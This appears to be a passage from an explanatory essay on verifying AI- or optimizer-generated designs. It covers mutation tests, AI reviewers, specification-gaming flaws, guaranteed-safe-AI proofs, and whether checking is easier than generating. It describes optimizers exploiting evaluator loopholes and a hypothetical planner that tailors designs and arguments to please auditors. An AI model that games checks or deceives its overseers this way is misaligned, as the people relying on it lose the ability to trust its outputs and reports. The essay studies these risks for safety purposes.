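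A *mutation test* checks whether the evaluator rejects a deliberately damaged solution. Suppose a program should sort [3, 1, 2]. A test that checks only the order rejects [3, 1, 2] but accepts [1, 2], [1, 1, 3] and an empty list. Anyone who tries these wrong answers before the search begins learns that the test is too weak. Thompson did something similar in 1996 when he adjusted his formula so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero.

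A program can generate some of the wrong answers by taking a correct solution and deleting or changing one small piece at a time. Given a correct cache policy, it might have deleted the few characters that limited the number of tokens. The damaged policy would have kept its whole cache and still scored well, which would have exposed the missing check before any search found it.

Mutation tests are less useful when the exploit looks nothing like a normal solution. Small changes to a creature that really jumps are unlikely to turn it into a tall pole with a heavy top. Some changes are also harmless, so when an altered solution passes, someone has to decide whether it is wrong.

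### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read a specification or solution and object to something that no fixed test covers. This makes it more flexible than the other checks, but harder to call only a check, because it may also work out why a solution succeeds. According to *Formal Conjectures*, people use language models to compare formal statements with their sources. AlphaProof looks for problems in new submissions before the maintainers add them to the collection.

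GPT-5 detected seven of the nine faulty problems in the EvilGenie experiment, which suggests that such reviews can work before anyone has seen a solution. AlphaEvolve's critique agent also caught common loopholes, although new ones appeared later. Nobody has tested AI reviewers on most of the older flaws, and a fair test would be difficult because many current models' training data probably includes descriptions of the famous ones.

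Adding reviewers helps less if they miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws. If their errors were independent, three reviewers would all miss only 0.1 percent. But if 5 percent of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, adding reviewers cannot reduce misses below 5 percent.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. The actual number was usually much higher. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from the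 same model. Writing code and reviewing it are different tasks, but these results are a reason to use reviewers from different developers and not to count their agreement as independent confirmation.

### Flaws against checks

The table applies the other checks to some of the known flaws. "Maybe" means the answer depends on which cases or limits people choose, and a dash means the check doesn't really apply. The entries are hindsight judgments, since nobody has run most of these checks on the original solutions.

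| Flaw | Rerun | New physical conditions | Second simulator or specification | Held-out tests | Conservation or plausibility limit | Exact arithmetic | Vacuity or mutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar with no water | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Maybe |
| Tone circuit tied to one chip | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Radios scored as oscillators | Maybe | Yes | Yes | – | No | – | Maybe |
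| Twitching swimmers | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| Aircraft brakes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Checkerboard structures | No | Yes | Yes | – | No | No | No |
| Falling pole scored as a jump | No | No | No | – | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Sorting program that returned an empty list | No | – | Maybe | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Stored compiler outputs | No | – | – | Yes | No | – | No |
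| Cache policy that kept every token | No | – | Maybe | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Polynomials with only odd coefficients | No | – | Maybe | – | – | – | Yes |
| Problem 707 with v = 0 | No | – | Maybe | – | – | – | No |

For designs made in a simulation, testing under "new physical conditions" means building them and trying them out. Dantzig would have discovered the problem with the vinegar diet as soon as he tried to follow it, but testing the faulty brakes could have destroyed an aircraft.

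### Who thought of the check?

At least one check could have caught each flaw in the table. But a check covers only the conditions somebody thought to include, and people wrote many of the best checks after they understood a flaw. Sims let his creatures settle before scoring them because he had seen them fall. Poudel and colleagues counted the tokens because they had found a policy that kept all of them.

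The table makes the checks look more obvious than they were. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable a surprise was once they know about it. The pneumonia researchers, for example, knew in the 1990s that better care could make a dangerous condition look safe. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would have prevented the asthma error, but not the similar one for chest pain, which they overlooked.

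This argument is weaker for physical trials, because they can expose a failure that nobody predicted. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron, and no theory of the circuits had given anyone a reason to try that. Dantzig tasted four bouillon cubes and learned that his diet needed a salt limit. Random tests can do the same for software. Knight and Leveson didn't have to foresee the mistake with cosines, because their million cases included some where it caused a wrong answer. But they needed a trusted program to compare with, and many new problems don't have one.

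Such trials cover only the conditions they sample. The average program in the 1986 experiment failed about 700 times in a million, so a program with that failure rate would pass 200 random tests about 87 percent of the time. Even the worst program, with 9,656 failures, had about a 14 percent chance of passing. After n random trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show this way that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability such software needs, even if several versions run together.

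A few trials can be more useful when the tester partly understands the design. Thompson suspected that neighboring components affected one another, so he moved his circuit to different silicon. This revealed a weakness that many more tests in the original corner would have missed.

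## When can a checked design be used if nobody understands it?

Thompson risked little by running a circuit he could not fully explain, since a failure would only have ruined an experiment. People who write about AI safety expect AI systems to produce designs, programs and plans that nobody can understand, some for uses where a failure could kill people. They disagree about whether such a design would be acceptable if it passed a check. They usually call checking "verification" and finding a solution "generation".

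### AI that works only on technical problems

In a proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure that its reasoning covered nothing else. Such a model might still predict how proteins fold, but it would have little information about people and so would be worse at deceiving them. One weakness is that a model limited to technical problems could still build another model without that limit.

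Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* explains why a check might be more trustworthy when the AI system being checked knows little about people. They imagine a very capable system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because of that model rather than because it is good.

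Let g be the share of all proposed designs that are good, and b the share that are bad but pass the audit. If every good design passes, then

P(good | passes) = g / (g + b)

Suppose half of the designs are good and every good design passes the audit. If the audit misses 10 percent of the bad ones, a design that passes has a 91 percent chance of being good. If the system can tailor its designs to please auditors and 80 percent of the bad ones pass, that chance falls to 56 percent.

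Kumar and Garrabrant admit that some of this problem remains even without a model of people. Engineers who reject a flawed design will adjust the system and try again until a design passes, which favors designs whose flaws the audit misses. On a hard problem where only 1 percent of designs are good and the audit passes 10 percent of the bad ones, the design they eventually approve has only a 9 percent chance of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure on a system that optimizes for approval directly.

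Caution is also needed with a system that has no information about its auditors. It can't exploit their psychology, but it can still exploit a gap in the specification. Layzell's algorithm had no model of people or of anything else, yet some of the circuits it evolved were radios that scored well as oscillators.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of high-risk AI to provide something closer to a proof of safety. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

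Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach in which nobody has to understand the AI system or the proof, only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code, much like Lean's kernel. But they also want people to be able to read the world model, so that regulators and the public can challenge its assumptions. People therefore still need to understand the specification, though not the solution.

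An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model completely. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

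(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. But somebody still has to estimate ε, which is hard when the error may come from something nobody thought of. Layzell would have had no obvious way to estimate the chance that his circuits would pick up radio signals.

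Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a reason to think such models can exist, but not that people could read them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and readable. They propose instead specifying a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them.

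The specification doesn't have to cover everything people want. It can be deliberately strict, ruling out some safe behavior along with the dangerous behavior, or it can cover one narrow property. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Even a guarantee about one narrow property can fail for physical reasons. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

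### Is checking easier than finding?

Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Cook (2024) uses this example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* to argue that an unreliable AI system is acceptable when its answers are far easier to verify than to generate.

People often expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. One commenter on the post adds that it is easy to make a number with exactly two large prime factors, but hard to recognize one.

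The problem becomes easy again if the person who made the number also supplies the factors. Other replies to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* extend this to programs. The checker can ask a program's author for a proof that it stops, and send back any program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. Wentworth's example is not a problem for a checker who may reject everything that isn't clearly right.

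Formal results support the view that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalizes the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking proposed ones. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that a verifier can make an intractable search tractable if it can detect whether an unfinished text can still be completed acceptably. Suppose only one string of 50 binary digits is acceptable. Guessing whole strings could take 2⁵⁰ attempts, about a million billion. With the verifier, 50 questions are enough, because each answer settles one more digit. But the verifier only applies the constraints people chose, so these results don't help if those constraints are wrong.

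Wentworth's more practical worry is about those constraints. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that close study would show most things in his house to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects safety research delegated to AI to have similar hidden faults, because people don't know what to look for. By his account, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks that checking is generally easy and that delegation can therefore work.

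One example in the discussion below the post is an AI system that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that one refrigerator best serves the buyer's long-term values. The buyer could have a proof assistant check every step, but might still not know whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct. This is misformalization again, except that there is no published problem to check the formal statement against.

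Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* answers that people gain enormously from relying on others' work, even when they can't evaluate all of it. Products often contain clever ideas that buyers never notice, and a refrigerator with a hidden fault is still better than one the buyer could build. This is a good argument for refrigerators, but it depends on the hidden faults being tolerable.

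### What the disagreement depends on

Cook's factoring problem has a complete specification, because the two numbers either multiply to the right product or they don't. Nobody can write a comparable condition for the best refrigerator. Supporters of guaranteed safety don't need such a condition if they can specify the particular harms they want to exclude. They disagree with Wentworth partly about how often people can specify those harms.

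An incomplete specification matters less if people can notice a failure and undo it. A leaking bottle is easy to return, but someone with a sore neck may never connect it with the height of their desk. Even an obvious failure can have a cause that is hard to find. The discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* includes a hypothetical one-time project that is expensive and works only if each of 100 workers does a separate job correctly. If each worker has a 99 percent chance of success, the project has a 37 percent chance. When it fails, no worker can easily tell whose job went wrong.

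The strength of the search also matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Layzell's radio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that powerful search can be risky even in a passive tool. Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce optimization pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. Suppose one design in 100 is good enough and one in 100,000 passes only through a loophole. A search that stops at the first design to pass has about a 0.1 percent chance of returning one that uses the loophole. A search for the highest score among a million designs would almost certainly return one if the loophole also gives an extreme score. Stopping early helps much less when good designs are rare. If they were as rare as designs that use the loophole, the first design to pass would be a false success half the time.

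People also have different failures in mind. In the replies to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one participant claims that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, the participant argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. One reply is that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. According to the same exchange, a meaningful chance of detecting fraud may be enough to make delegation useful, but it would not be enough if a single undetected fault could cause a catastrophe.

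The person who accepts that risk may not be the one who suffers from it. A manufacturer that saves money on a hidden part, for example, leaves the buyer with the consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide together how much risk is acceptable, as regulators do when they set limits for nuclear plants and aircraft. Their approach would give the public a stated probability to debate, though that probability would be only as reliable as the world model behind it.

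### An identity for multiplying matrices

Some mathematical results need no explanation before people use them. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications of their entries. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Two of his products are

p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Expanding the brackets shows that p + q = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the upper-right entry of the answer. A reader can confirm this without knowing how Strassen thought of it.

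A computer can check any method of this kind in the same way. Suppose the method uses R products, and product r multiplies a combination of entries of A, with coefficients uᵣ, by a combination of entries of B, with coefficients vᵣ. Let wᵣ be the weights with which product r enters the answer. The method is correct if

Σᵣ uᵣ(i, j) · vᵣ(k, l) · wᵣ(m, n) = 1 when j = k, i = m and l = n, and 0 otherwise

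for every choice of the six indices. There are 64 of these equations for 2 by 2 matrices and 4,096 for 4 by 4 ones. If they all hold in exact arithmetic, the method works for every pair of matrices of that size, including those nobody has tried. The search for such a method can be as wide as anyone likes, because the evaluator makes no errors for it to exploit.

The intended use can still add a condition. To multiply large matrices quickly, programmers repeatedly split each one into four blocks and apply the 2 by 2 method to the blocks. Unlike with numbers, the order of multiplication generally matters for blocks, so a method that relies on ab = ba would pass every test on ordinary numbers but fail on blocks. The equations above exclude such a method because every product keeps the entries of A on the left.

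A correct method might also be slow on a real processor or magnify rounding errors. Users can measure both and go back to the old method if they are disappointed.

### A circuit for one room

A laboratory could reasonably use Thompson's tone circuit on the same corner of the same chip in the same room where it was tested. The conditions of use would be almost the same as those of the test, so the specification would not need to cover other chips or climates.

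Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup. In the laboratory, a thermometer could trigger a switch to an ordinary clocked circuit if the chip became too hot or cold. But a thermometer would not detect a dependence like the one on Layzell's soldering iron.

The laboratory could also test the output directly by playing the two known tones once an hour. A lasting failure would then go undetected for at most an hour, whatever its cause, but an intermittent one could go undetected for much longer. If the circuit misbehaved 1 percent of the time at random, it would have a 79 percent chance of passing all 24 tests in a day.

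Whether that is good enough depends on what the output controls. A wrong reading on a display does little harm, and an engineer can replace the circuit the next day. If the output opened a valve on a pressurized tank, a wrong reading could injure someone before the next test, so using the same circuit on the same evidence would be reckless.

### A bridge and a medicine

Bridges have to survive conditions that nobody can reproduce in a test. Loading a finished bridge with trucks for an afternoon shows that it can carry them that day, but gives little evidence of whether it will withstand rust, metal fatigue or an unusual wind 30 years later. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Better materials and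 inspections also contributed to the reduction.

Trials alone could hardly establish such a low rate. To be 95 percent confident that a new type of bridge fails less than 0.4 percent of the time in its first decade, engineers would have to watch about 750 of them stand for ten years without a collapse. A collapse could also kill people who had not agreed to the experiment. Engineers rely instead on a theory of loads and materials. If an optimizer returned a strange new shape, they would need a reason to believe the theory still held for it.

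Medicines are different because doctors have long used some, such as lithium and general anesthetics, without fully understanding how they work. Theory also helps less with medicines. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells. Researchers have to learn those facts from observation.

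They limit the danger by testing a drug in stages. Suppose a serious side effect occurs promptly in one patient in 1,000:

| People who take the drug | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 |

A trial of 3,000 people would probably reveal the side effect after about three cases, whereas giving the drug to a million patients immediately would cause about 1,000. Doctors would still have to recognize that the drug was responsible, which is difficult if the illness is common anyway.

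Staged drug trials work well when harm appears quickly and grows with the number of people exposed. Participants have also agreed to the risk and can stop taking the drug. But a drug with a side effect that takes ten years to appear could pass every stage of a two-year trial. Researchers with some understanding of the drug, such as evidence that it accumulates in the liver, would know to monitor participants for longer.

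### Designs that are easier to check

People can also make checking easier by limiting what the optimizer may propose. The replies to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* give websites as an example. Most websites don't let users enter raw HTML, the code that defines a web page, because it is hard to check that someone else's HTML is harmless, even though harmless HTML is easy to write. Many sites accept only a simpler notation such as Markdown, which their own software converts into HTML.

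A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives a more general reason why restricting the search helps. People who write their own solution can stay within methods they know, while a checker has to deal with whatever others send. A restricted search gives the checker some of that advantage. For bridges, the optimizer might choose only the dimensions of an ordinary truss, whose behavior engineers already know how to calculate. For medicines, it might vary molecules within a family that has a long safety record.

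Such restrictions can exclude designs that work, as the usual digital rules would have excluded Thompson's circuit. They can also fail to exclude dangerous designs. A small change to a familiar molecule can make it poisonous, and an ordinary truss can stand on unstable ground.

Another compromise is to require an explanation only for the parts that safety depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can specify safety for a driverless car as a whole even when they can't define correct behavior for the component that recognizes objects. If a separate, well-understood system always kept the car slow enough to stop within the distance its sensors had confirmed to be clear, engineers might not need to explain every other part. They would still need to know when the sensors could wrongly report a clear road.

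If the AI system that produced the design also explains it, the explanation needs its own test. Kumar and Garrabrant's imaginary transit planner also supplied arguments for its design, and a system that knew what people find convincing could produce more convincing arguments for a bad network. A useful explanation makes a prediction that could prove false. Thompson tested his explanation of how his circuit kept time by heating the chip, and the prediction held.

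Under a more demanding proposal, microscope AI, developers would train a model to make predictions, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves, rather than have the model propose actions. This depends on tools that can extract the knowledge in a form people understand. It is also too slow for decisions that have to be made every second, so it would suit designing a bridge better than controlling a car in traffic.
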